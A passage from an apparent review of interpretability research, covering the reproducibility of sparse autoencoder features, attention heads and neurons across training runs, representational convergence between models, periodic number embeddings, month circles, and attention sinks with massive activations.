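The most stable SAE type reconstructs the activations worst. Its stability may come partly from its penalty, which can favour the same combined feature in every run. Features that are stable across SAE seeds may also still be wrong. TopK is among the least stable types here, yet it recovered far more of the planted features than the other types did in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

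The share of unstable features also depends on the network and layer, so a single percentage for the reproducibility of SAE features would mean very little. For TopK SAEs of the same size, the unstable share was 21.9% in layer 4 of GPT-2, 3.1% in layer 10, and 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. With 65,536 features on layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it was 46.8%.

Researchers can make features more stable by changing the training. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. They called a feature alive if its detector and its decoder direction were at least roughly aligned. Across three seeds, the share of alive features that strictly matched rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty made about 90% of the features collapse. In one setting, the number alive fell from 16,384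 to 1,699, so the number of matching features rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones, but they did not test this.

Researchers can also pool the results of several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. But the further training moved some features towards directions that reappeared less often, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction, even if no single one is necessary.

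The latest check, from October 2026, varied the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. A feature had a strict match in the reference if matching by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner, with both similarities above 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million, but reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million.

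Under a looser criterion, which required only that the encoder and decoder give the same partner, 66.6% of features already matched at 5 million tokens. But features matched this way can be unrelated. One pair from a ReLU SAE matched a feature for medical words with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the data but did not test new seeds. In two of the three example pairs they describe, the paired features have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely by chance and suggests that the SAEs started from the same initial weights. If so, SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less. Their experiment also doesn't show whether two SAEs would agree if both learned from 500 million tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs trained on equal amounts of data. As they increased the amount from 10 million to 10 billion tokens,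 the unstable share fell early on and then levelled off at around 8%, so more data reduced the dependence on the seed in that setting but didn't remove it.

### Attention heads under new seeds

Researchers who retrain a network must match its parts across runs before comparing them. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) match attention heads by the share of attention they give to each token. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, with 50 runs for each configuration that had two, four or eight layers and five runs for each that had twelve.

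For each prompt *p*, a head *h* in run *m* produces a table of attention shares, $A_h^m(p)$. Bali and colleagues treat this table as one long vector. They calculate its cosine similarity with the corresponding vector for every head *h*′ in the same layer of run *n*, average over a set *P* of 100 prompts, and keep the best match. Averaging over the other runs gives the head's stability:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \ne m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\cos\big(A_h^m(p),\, A_{h'}^n(p)\big)$$

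In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and then rose again. The dip was larger in deeper models. Bali and colleagues also ablated individual heads. In later layers, less stable heads tended to matter more than other heads in the same layer, although the correlations were small and noisy. Unstable SAE features, by contrast, had little effect. A circuit that runs through the middle of a network may therefore depend on important heads that are hard to find again in another training run.

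The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose one head gives all its attention to the first token, and another spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. On a prompt of *n* tokens, their cosine similarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n}{n}}$$

Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but some of the fall is probably arithmetic. Two heads that follow different rules can have a stability of 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for fifty, even though neither rule changes. On very short prompts, a stability of 0.70 could therefore describe heads that do quite different things.

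The dip in the middle layers may also partly reflect how similar the heads within each layer are. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while those in the middle are more distinct. A good match is easier to find when all the candidates are alike. A stricter score would subtract a head's typical similarity to heads in its layer.

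Bali and colleagues also repeated the runs with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that applies weight decay separately from its other updates. In the deeper models, and in all the models without MLPs, this made the heads clearly more stable across runs and typically left prediction quality almost unchanged. Whether a head counts as reproducible therefore depends partly on the choice of optimizer.

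The residual stream seemed more stable than the attention heads that write into it. But the team measured the stream with a different score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations of the activation space. Two runs can have a high CKA and still represent the same information along different directions, so the scores for the heads and the stream aren't directly comparable.

### Neurons that recur

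Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used a baseline when they compared five GPT-2 models with different seeds on 5 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation between its activations and those of any neuron in another model. They then applied a random rotation to the second model's layer, which mixes its neurons, repeated the search, and subtracted the new maximum from the old one. They called a neuron universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron with a best correlation of 0.80, and 0.25 after rotation, has an excess correlation of 0.55 and counts as universal.

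By this measure, 4.7% of GPT-2's 36,864 neurons were universal after 100,000 training steps, and 5.7%, or about 2,100, were after 300,000. A threshold of 0.4 would raise the second figure to 11.3%, and a threshold of 0.6 would lower it to 2.4%. The term "universal" is loose here, since models were compared in pairs and a neuron needed a match in only one other model. Neurons that were stable across runs also tended to be stable across training steps. More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, rising to more than 90% in the last layers. The rates were lower in the middle layers, consistent with the dip that Bali and colleagues found for heads.

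Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions much more than ablating the others. According to the paper, ablating all the non-universal neurons had a minimal effect, which would mean that about 94% of GPT-2's MLP neurons contribute almost nothing. It seems more likely that the control group was smaller than this description implies. The result is only suggestive without knowing the group's exact size and the average activity of its neurons.

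### Agreement that rises and falls during training

Training runs may agree for uninteresting reasons, and tracking their agreement over the course of training can reveal this. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the predictions of five Pythia runs at each of five model sizes. For every context, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between runs, which is zero when two models assign the same probability to every possible next token and grows as their predictions differ. They found that agreement between runs went through four phases during training.

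Until about step 16, the models gave nearly equal probability to every token and changed little. Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more alike because they were all learning how common each token is, regardless of context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they began to use context and their predictions diverged sharply, even though each model was improving. After that, agreement slowly recovered in the larger models. The recovery began when in-context learning improved, which suggests a link with induction heads but doesn't establish one.

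The early convergence shows that simple data frequencies can produce agreement between runs. At step 256, the runs agreed strongly, although the models had learned hardly anything about language except how often each token occurs. Frequency still mattered at the end of training. The runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the", but their predictions for rare tokens differed more than they had before training. These results concern outputs, and two runs can compute the same prediction in different ways.

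### Do different models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence was that similarity scores between models rose with the models' size and ability.

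CKA is one such score. Two networks process the same *n* inputs, for example photographs in one case and their captions in the other. Let *X* and *Y* be tables of the resulting activations, with one row per input and one column per dimension, after subtracting the average of each column. In its simplest form,

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert \;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

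where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if the two representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that unrelated representations don't score zero. Any two columns of random numbers will correlate slightly in a finite sample, and wide networks have very many pairs of columns. If *X* and *Y* are independent noise with widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, and every column has variance 1, the squared covariances between their columns add up on average to

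$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

For two unrelated representations of equal width *d*, the expected centered kernel alignment (CKA) is approximately *d*/(*n* + *d*), where *n* is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.09 for a width of 100 and 0.5 for a width of 1,000. Larger models are usually wider, so their representations can appear to converge even if they have nothing in common.

The number of layers causes a similar problem. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers have 2,304. If each pair had an independent 1% chance of exceeding some threshold by luck, the chance that at least one pair exceeded it would be 76% for the smaller models and almost 100% for the larger ones. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect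 is smaller, but deeper models still tend to get higher scores by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the rows of *Y*, so that each photograph, for example, has the wrong caption. This destroys any relationship between the two representations but keeps their widths and internal structure. For every shuffle, the researcher repeats the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. The 95th percentile of the results, with the real score included among them, can serve as the threshold *c*. If *T* is the real score and 1 the highest possible one, the calibrated score is

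$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left\{\frac{T - c}{1 - c},\; 0\right\}$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and 0 if the threshold is 0.65.

After calibration, the rise in similarity with model size largely disappeared for CKA and other measures that compare whole representations, but it remained for measures that compare local neighbourhoods. One of these, mutual *k*-nearest neighbours, finds the *k* inputs closest to a given input in each model and calculates the share common to both. For unrelated representations, its expected value among *n* inputs is *k*/(*n* − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, whatever the width of the models. The distances to these neighbours did not converge in the same way. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry.

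*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbourhood score is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To get a global score that ignores distances, the paper uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links that connects all *n* inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

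They also made versions of the local and the global score that take distance into account. A shared link between inputs *i* and *j* then counts only as much as

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\big|\log D_X(i,j) - \log D_Y(i,j)\big|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the distances in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. Across vision and language models, agreement on which inputs are related survived calibration and generally grew with ability, both locally and globally. As the distance test became stricter, agreement weakened at both scales, and the trend with ability flattened. A comparison of video and text models gave the same pattern. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations at every scale, and much less on distances.

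The global half of this conclusion needs some caution. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. Suppose two models both place "cat" next to "dog" and "car" next to "truck". One model's tree joins the two pairs by linking "dog" to "car", and the other's by linking "cat" to "truck". The trees share two of their three links but differ in the only one that connects animals with vehicles. Showing global agreement would require scoring the long links separately.

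The distance test also becomes much stricter as τ falls. If two models' rescaled distances differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, but for less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. You et al. used values as low as τ = 0.0001. Even two seeds of the same model might fail a test that strict, so the results at moderate settings are better evidence of whether geometry converges.

Neither study can show why the models agree. Shuffling the captions tests only whether the models' representations are related at all, and two models can pass by learning the same coincidence. If most waterbirds in a set of photographs are on lakes, and the captions mention the lakes, an image model and a language model may both place ducks close to water. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes convergence partly to shared training data. Convergence also doesn't guarantee that a shared pattern is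 usable, as the periodic number patterns in language models illustrate.

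## Retraining with one ingredient changed

When models converge on a pattern, the reason could be anything they have in common, such as their training data, tokenizer or architecture. Researchers can narrow this down by retraining a network with one of these ingredients changed and the others held fixed. If the pattern disappears, the ingredient was necessary for it in that setting. If the pattern survives, it may come from something else, or the changed ingredient may have been one of two sources that were each enough to produce it.

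### Periodic number patterns

*Convergent Evolution* used this method to trace the source of the periodic number patterns. It started with the models' learned token vectors, or embeddings. The Llama 3 tokenizer has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that uses it has *N* = 1,000 number embeddings in numerical order. If *e*(*n*) is the embedding of *n*, the power at period *T* is

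$$P_T = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\,\exp(-2\pi i n/T)\Big\rVert^2$$

The sum compares the embeddings with a wave that repeats every *T* numbers. For *T* = 2, the wave alternates between +1 and −1.

The power peaked at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, in recurrent models such as Mamba, and in two older methods, GloVe and FastText, that give each word a fixed vector. The same peaks appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

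To test whether a simple classifier could use this structure, the researchers trained three networks on the same 10 billion tokens: a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent design) and an LSTM (a much older one). They then used a linear probe to predict each number's remainder from its embedding. In the table, a score of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. With ten possible remainders, a score of 85 means the probe is right about 87% of the time.

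| Source of the embedding | Remainder after division by 2 | Remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Chance | Chance |
| Raw token frequencies | Chance | Chance |

The raw frequencies were always likely to do badly, since they give the probe only one value per number. The LSTM's failure is more surprising, because its embeddings had as many dimensions as the transformer's and a stronger signal at period 10.

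### A strong period that a probe can't read

A theorem in the paper explains how this is possible. It proves that the periodic signal can be as strong as one likes while no linear classifier does noticeably better than guessing. The proof builds such embeddings from a single value per number, and a small version of it uses the numbers 0 to 7 and period 2. Let *r* be the remainder after division by 2 and *m* the block, so that 0 and 1 are in block 0, 2 and 3 in block 1, and so on. The embedding is

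$$e = r + Bm$$

where *B* sets how far apart the blocks are.

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *m* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| *e* with *B* = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| *e* with *B* = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

With *B* = 0.1, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.3 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.3, so a threshold at 0.65 separates them perfectly. With *B* = 1, the even numbers are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the odd ones at 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the best threshold classifies only 5 of the 8 correctly. The power at period 2 is the same in both cases because each odd number sits exactly 1 higher than the even number in its block. The alternating sum over the four blocks is therefore −4, and the power is 16/8 = 2. With 1,000 numbers instead of 8 and *B* = 1, the best threshold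 would classify only 50.1% of them correctly.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can ignore the differences between blocks if they lie along different directions from the periodic signal. In the LSTM, they mostly lay along the same directions. The paper calculated how well the remainders separate along the best possible direction, relative to the variation among numbers with the same remainder. For period 10, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer. The power doesn't show this difference because it sums the signal over all dimensions.

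The theorem also states that without any power at period *T* or its harmonics (the faster waves that fit into the same period), no linear probe can beat chance. This is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd ones have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so there is no power at period 2, but a threshold at zero still sorts four of the six correctly. The statement holds for logistic regression, which the paper used to fit its probes, because logistic regression learns nothing from groups with equal averages.

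### Separating the sources of the number pattern

*Convergent Evolution* next kept the transformer and its optimizer fixed and changed the data. The table gives the probe's score for the remainder after division by 10.

| Change to the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact with one another | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| No number can interact with another | 45.0 |
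| Context cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Context cut to 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context cut to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Runs of numbers replaced by runs from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with the overall frequencies kept | Chance |

The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 hardly changed under any of these alterations, even the last, which leaves only the frequencies intact. The frequencies alone are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but a probe can read remainders only if the model was trained on numbers in context. Both the surrounding words and other nearby numbers contribute. The results for short contexts are harder to interpret, because a model given only two tokens at a time is also a much worse language model.

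The LSTM and the transformer differ in many ways, including their number of weights, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. A better experiment added residual connections to the LSTM. These connections, which transformers also have, add each layer's input to its output. The score rose from chance to 85 for division by 2 and to 39 for division by 10. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference. The lack of residual connections therefore explains much, but not all, of the gap between the two models.

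The optimizer mattered too, but the better one depended on the architecture. For division by 10, the transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW. Mamba-2, another recurrent design, did slightly better with AdamW, scoring 80.1 compared with 76.7 with Muon.

A model can also learn the pattern without ordinary text. The paper describes transformers trained only on addition, using numbers of up to nine digits that the tokenizer split into groups of three. To produce each group of the answer, the model had to add two groups and a possible carry, then keep the remainder after division by 1,000. With either optimizer, probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When each number and sum was a single token, the task involved no remainders. The periods then varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

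The choice of base also affected the result. Training on addition in base 15 produced readable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15, while training in base 16 produced none. The paper's explanation is that a model can split the problem into two smaller ones in bases 10 and 15, which are products of two different primes, but not in base 16, which is a power of 2. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model adding in base 16 could still work out separately whether the answer is odd.

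The same periods can therefore come from word counts, from the contexts in which numbers occur or from practice at addition. The paper offers some evidence that readable remainders are useful. When both transformers were trained further on addition, the one first trained on the original text learned faster than the one first trained on random numbers. But the second model had also missed everything else that can be learned about numbers from text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the geometry.

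### The months in a circle

Language models place the months of the year in a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this arrangement from how often words occur near each other. They worked with simple word-embedding models, which learn vectors whose dot products approximate

$$M_{ij} \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

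Here $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the frequencies of the two words, and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which they occur together. The value is positive when the words appear together more often than they would by chance.

The derivation assumes that for any two months, this value depends only on the time between them, so that January and March are as closely associated as June and August. An invented example with four seasons shows why a circle follows. Let the value be 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones. These vectors reproduce all the values, up to rounding:

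| Season | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Spring | (0.89, 0, 0.32, 0.32) |
| Summer | (0, 0.89, −0.32, 0.32) |
| Autumn | (−0.89, 0, 0.32, 0.32) |
| Winter | (0, −0.89, −0.32, 0.32) |

The last coordinate is the same for all four and disappears when we subtract the average. The first two place the seasons at equal distances around a circle, and the third adds a small ripple. For twelve months numbered *m*, the coordinates come in pairs of the form

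$$a_k\cos\frac{2\pi k m}{12}, \qquad a_k\sin\frac{2\pi k m}{12}$$

In real text, the association between months fades roughly exponentially with the time between them, so $a_k$ shrinks as *k* grows and the once-a-year wave (*k* = 1) dominates. The same theory predicts an open curve for historical years, which don't wrap around. Karkada and colleagues found that the theory agreed well with embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of large language models.

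Karkada and colleagues then removed the statistics that their derivation started from by deleting every entry for a pair of months from the co-occurrence table. They computed new embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and the months, leaving out the ambiguous "May", still formed a circle in the right order. The missing information came from how often the months occur near other words, which also depends on the time of year. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December", and "beach" near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. The experiment used word embeddings, so it is not yet known whether a language model retrained on such altered text would behave the same way.

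### Whether a statistical origin makes a pattern meaningless

A pattern derived from word counts can still reflect something real, because the counts have causes too. Months that are close together share weather, holidays and harvests, so people write about them in similar ways. The circle reflects this real regularity, which reached the model through text. The period-10 signal in number frequencies comes from the habit of writing round numbers, which has much less to do with arithmetic than the seasons have to do with the calendar. To judge whether a pattern from the data is a coincidence, we need to know what caused the statistics and whether that cause will continue.

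Even a pattern with a lasting cause may play no part in the task it seems suited to. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does not rotate August halfway round a circle of months, although that would be a convenient method.

Feucht and colleagues' evidence comes partly from where the circle appears. Probes found it at the month's own token throughout the network. The model combines the month and the number at the question's last token in layer 18, but probes couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer there until layers 22 to 25. The researchers also copied part of the model's activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months. The model then answered "February" about as often as it normally gives the right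 month.

The model did the addition using periodic features with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but not 12. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in that layer, handled months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The periodic number features and the circle of months both originate in text statistics, but the number features carried out the addition, while the circle seems to have had no part in it. The circle may still matter for other tasks, such as associating months with seasons.

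### Attention sinks and massive activations

The architecture can produce patterns as widespread as those from the data. Attention sinks occur in most large language models, usually on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. The same token usually also has massive activations, meaning that a few entries in its activation vector are hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested how little massive activations depend on a token's meaning. They put every token in the vocabularies of seven Llama and Qwen models in first position, and at least 98% of each model's tokens developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text, except for full stops, line breaks and similar separators. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 attention and MLP blocks, block 14 adds the extreme values to the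 residual stream, where they stay until blocks 70 and 72 cancel them with equally large values of the opposite sign.

The values become useful to attention through normalisation, a step that rescales each token's activations before every block. In the simplest version, a vector *h* with *d* entries becomes

$$\tilde h = \sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

Suppose one token has the activations (1000, 1, −2, 3) and another has (1000, −4, 2, 1). After normalisation, both are almost exactly (2, 0, 0, 0). Every token with massive activations therefore gives the next block nearly the same input, and an attention head can learn to detect that input and direct spare attention to those tokens.

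A head has spare attention because of softmax, the function that turns its scores for the tokens into shares. If $s_j$ is the score of token *j*, its share is

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

A head's attention shares add up to one even if every score is very low. When no token is relevant, the attention must still go somewhere, and the common explanation is that most of it goes to a token from which the head reads very little.

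Researchers agree less about how the extreme values arise. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues traced them to an MLP block whose output grows with the square of the input along one direction. Their derivation assumes that the block's nonlinear function passes these inputs through nearly unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this assumption holds for only a few models. It finds instead that the value at a single position in the block's input triggers the massive activations when it passes a threshold.

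Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found a related pattern in image transformers, where a few image patches, mostly in plain backgrounds, had unusually large activation vectors. They proposed that the network reuses these uninformative patches for internal calculations. When they retrained the network with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, the outliers disappeared from the image patches. Attention maps became smoother, and the models did better at tasks that require a prediction for every part of an image. In the original account, as summarised in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), the outlier patches lose information about their own part of the image and hold information about the whole. If so, the information they hold is useful but stored in an inconvenient place. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025)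 identified the neurons that create the outliers and imitated registers by editing those neurons' activations in already trained models.

### Removing sinks and massive activations separately

Sinks and massive activations usually occur together. To test whether one causes the other, Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one setting at a time. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads that strongly favour the first token.

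| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that bounds each value separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current representation | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| A gate on each head that ignores the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
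| Heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss calculated only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation largely removes massive activations but keeps the sinks, so sinks don't need massive activations. In the last row, where the training loss ignored the beginning of each text, sinks became much rarer while the largest activation grew tenfold. Sun and colleagues conclude that the two patterns coincide because of how transformers are usually built, and that either can be removed without harming the model's predictions. The table supports this for most of the changes. The narrow heads are an exception, but they also greatly reduce the model's capacity for attention. Small differences in perplexity are hard to interpret because the paper reports only one value per setting.

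The gates in the table follow Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. If *Y* is a head's output and *X* is the normalised representation of the current token, the gated output is

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

The function σ turns each entry of *XW* into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, even without a sink. Qiu and colleagues tested several gates in a model with 15 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens.

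| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Different for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Applied to each attended token's contribution, before the head mixes them | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Different for each head, but never below one half | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The best gate also raised scores on knowledge and mathematics benchmarks by about two points. Extra weights alone don't explain this, since using the same number of extra weights for more attention heads reduced the perplexity only to 5.95.

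Gates can improve perplexity without removing the sink, so the improvement doesn't show that the sink had been holding the model back. The gate that can't fall below one half left the sink almost unchanged but still produced nearly half of the improvement. The shared gate produced about 85% of it, even though the first token kept 30% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the nonlinear step that any of these gates adds between two linear ones, which is unrelated to sinks.

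Removing sinks may help more with long texts. Qiu and colleagues took two smaller versions of the model, one gated and one ungated, and extended them to 32,000 tokens with further training. The two scored almost the same on a long-context benchmark, 79.8 for the gated model and 79.5 for the ungated one. When the researchers stretched the limit to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how the models encode position, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest that a sink tuned to one range of positions adapts poorly to this change, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

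It is also unclear why the gate shrinks massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) offers one account, based on experiments with Pythia-410M. When thousands of later tokens attend to the first one, the corrections that training sends back through attention accumulate at that token, which may encourage extreme values. The gate weakens each correction, even if the attention shares stay the same. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) still lists how gating works during training as poorly understood, and notes that no standard tests exist for comparing gates.

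### The dispute over what sinks are for

Some researchers regard sinks and massive activations mainly as defects. Qiu and colleagues describe sinks as an inefficiency. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly within one layer and then keep nearly the same direction, which makes the representations less diverse and restricts later attention. According to the same paper, Gu and colleagues described sinks as biases that carry no information and arise because softmax makes attention shares sum to one.

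Others have found signs that models depend on these patterns. Sun and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Oh and colleagues in which disturbing the weights behind massive activations made performance collapse. They also cite a 2025 theory by Queipo-de Llano and colleagues that massive activations make the model compress its representations in the middle layers. Sun and colleagues think sinks act as a learned gate that lets a head ignore distant text when only the nearby words matter. This would explain why sinks became rare in models trained only on positions with a long text before them.

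The two sides are partly answering different questions. A finished model may fail without its massive activations because its other weights developed around them, while a model trained with a different architecture may never need them. Retraining experiments can test only the second case, and there the evidence is fairly strong that neither pattern is necessary for good predictions, at least in models of the sizes tested.

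But when an architecture removes the sink, what the sink did may continue elsewhere. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tested this in a model with 124 million weights by adding a constant to the denominator of softmax:

$$\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The number *b* is the learned score of a phantom token that has no content. If ten real tokens all score 0 and *b* is 5, the phantom gets about 94% of the attention. With this option, the first token's share fell to 0.5%, and the attention moved to the phantom. In gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model with the same feature, the phantom gets 34% to 48% of the attention. Two gates that the same study tested without the phantom left the sink on the first token, so gating doesn't always work as it did for Qiu and colleagues.

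These results suggest that heads often need a way to contribute nothing. The first token provides one in an ordinary transformer, and a phantom or a suitable gate provides one in a modified transformer. The choice of the first token and the size of its activations are by-products of the architecture, but the heads' ability to contribute nothing probably isn't.

Sun and colleagues found that the sink ratio tends to rise as training goes better, which they take as another sign that sinks are useful. Doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens raised the ratio from 46% to 63% and reduced the perplexity from 10.1 to 9.5. But a high sink ratio is not a reliable sign of a good model, even within one family of architectures. Letting the learning rate fall less towards the end of training also raised the ratio, to 57%, while worsening the perplexity to 10.7. Replacing the MLP's nonlinear function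 raised the ratio to 69% without changing the perplexity.

It is also uncertain how far these findings extend to newer systems. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence for gating comes from models with full softmax attention, at most 15 billion weights and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Developers now deploy models with other forms of attention and much longer contexts, where heads may have more irrelevant text to ignore and may ignore it in different ways.

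## Interventions that test whether the network uses a pattern

To find out whether a trained network uses a pattern it contains, researchers change the network's activations while it processes an input and observe the effect on the output. Retraining experiments can't show whether the network uses the pattern.

### Four kinds of intervention

A tiny network could add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, by computing one activation, *u* = *a* + *b*, and another, *w* = *c*, then outputting *u* + *w*. For the input (1, 2, 4), *u* is 3, *w* is 4 and the output is 7.

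Ablating *u* by setting it to zero changes the answer from 7 to 4. Many researchers instead set the activation to its average over many inputs, because it may never be zero in normal operation. To ablate a direction *d* on which the layer has activation *f*, researchers subtract *fd* from the layer's activations. The size of the change means little without a control, so the test of the synergistic core compared ablating its heads with ablating random ones.

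Steering adds a chosen amount along a direction. Adding 2 to *u* raises the answer to 9. This shows that the output responds to *u*, but the network might never vary *u* in that way by itself.

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on a different input. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the effect of a component *e* as

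$$S_e = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $M_e(x')$ is the component's activation on the other input *x*′, and *Y*(*x*, *m*) is the output on *x* when the component has the value *m*. If *x* is (1, 2, 4) and *x*′ is (5, 2, 4), copying *u* changes the answer from 7 to 11. Copying *w* has no effect, because *c* is 4 in both inputs. A component can therefore look irrelevant if it has the same value on both inputs.

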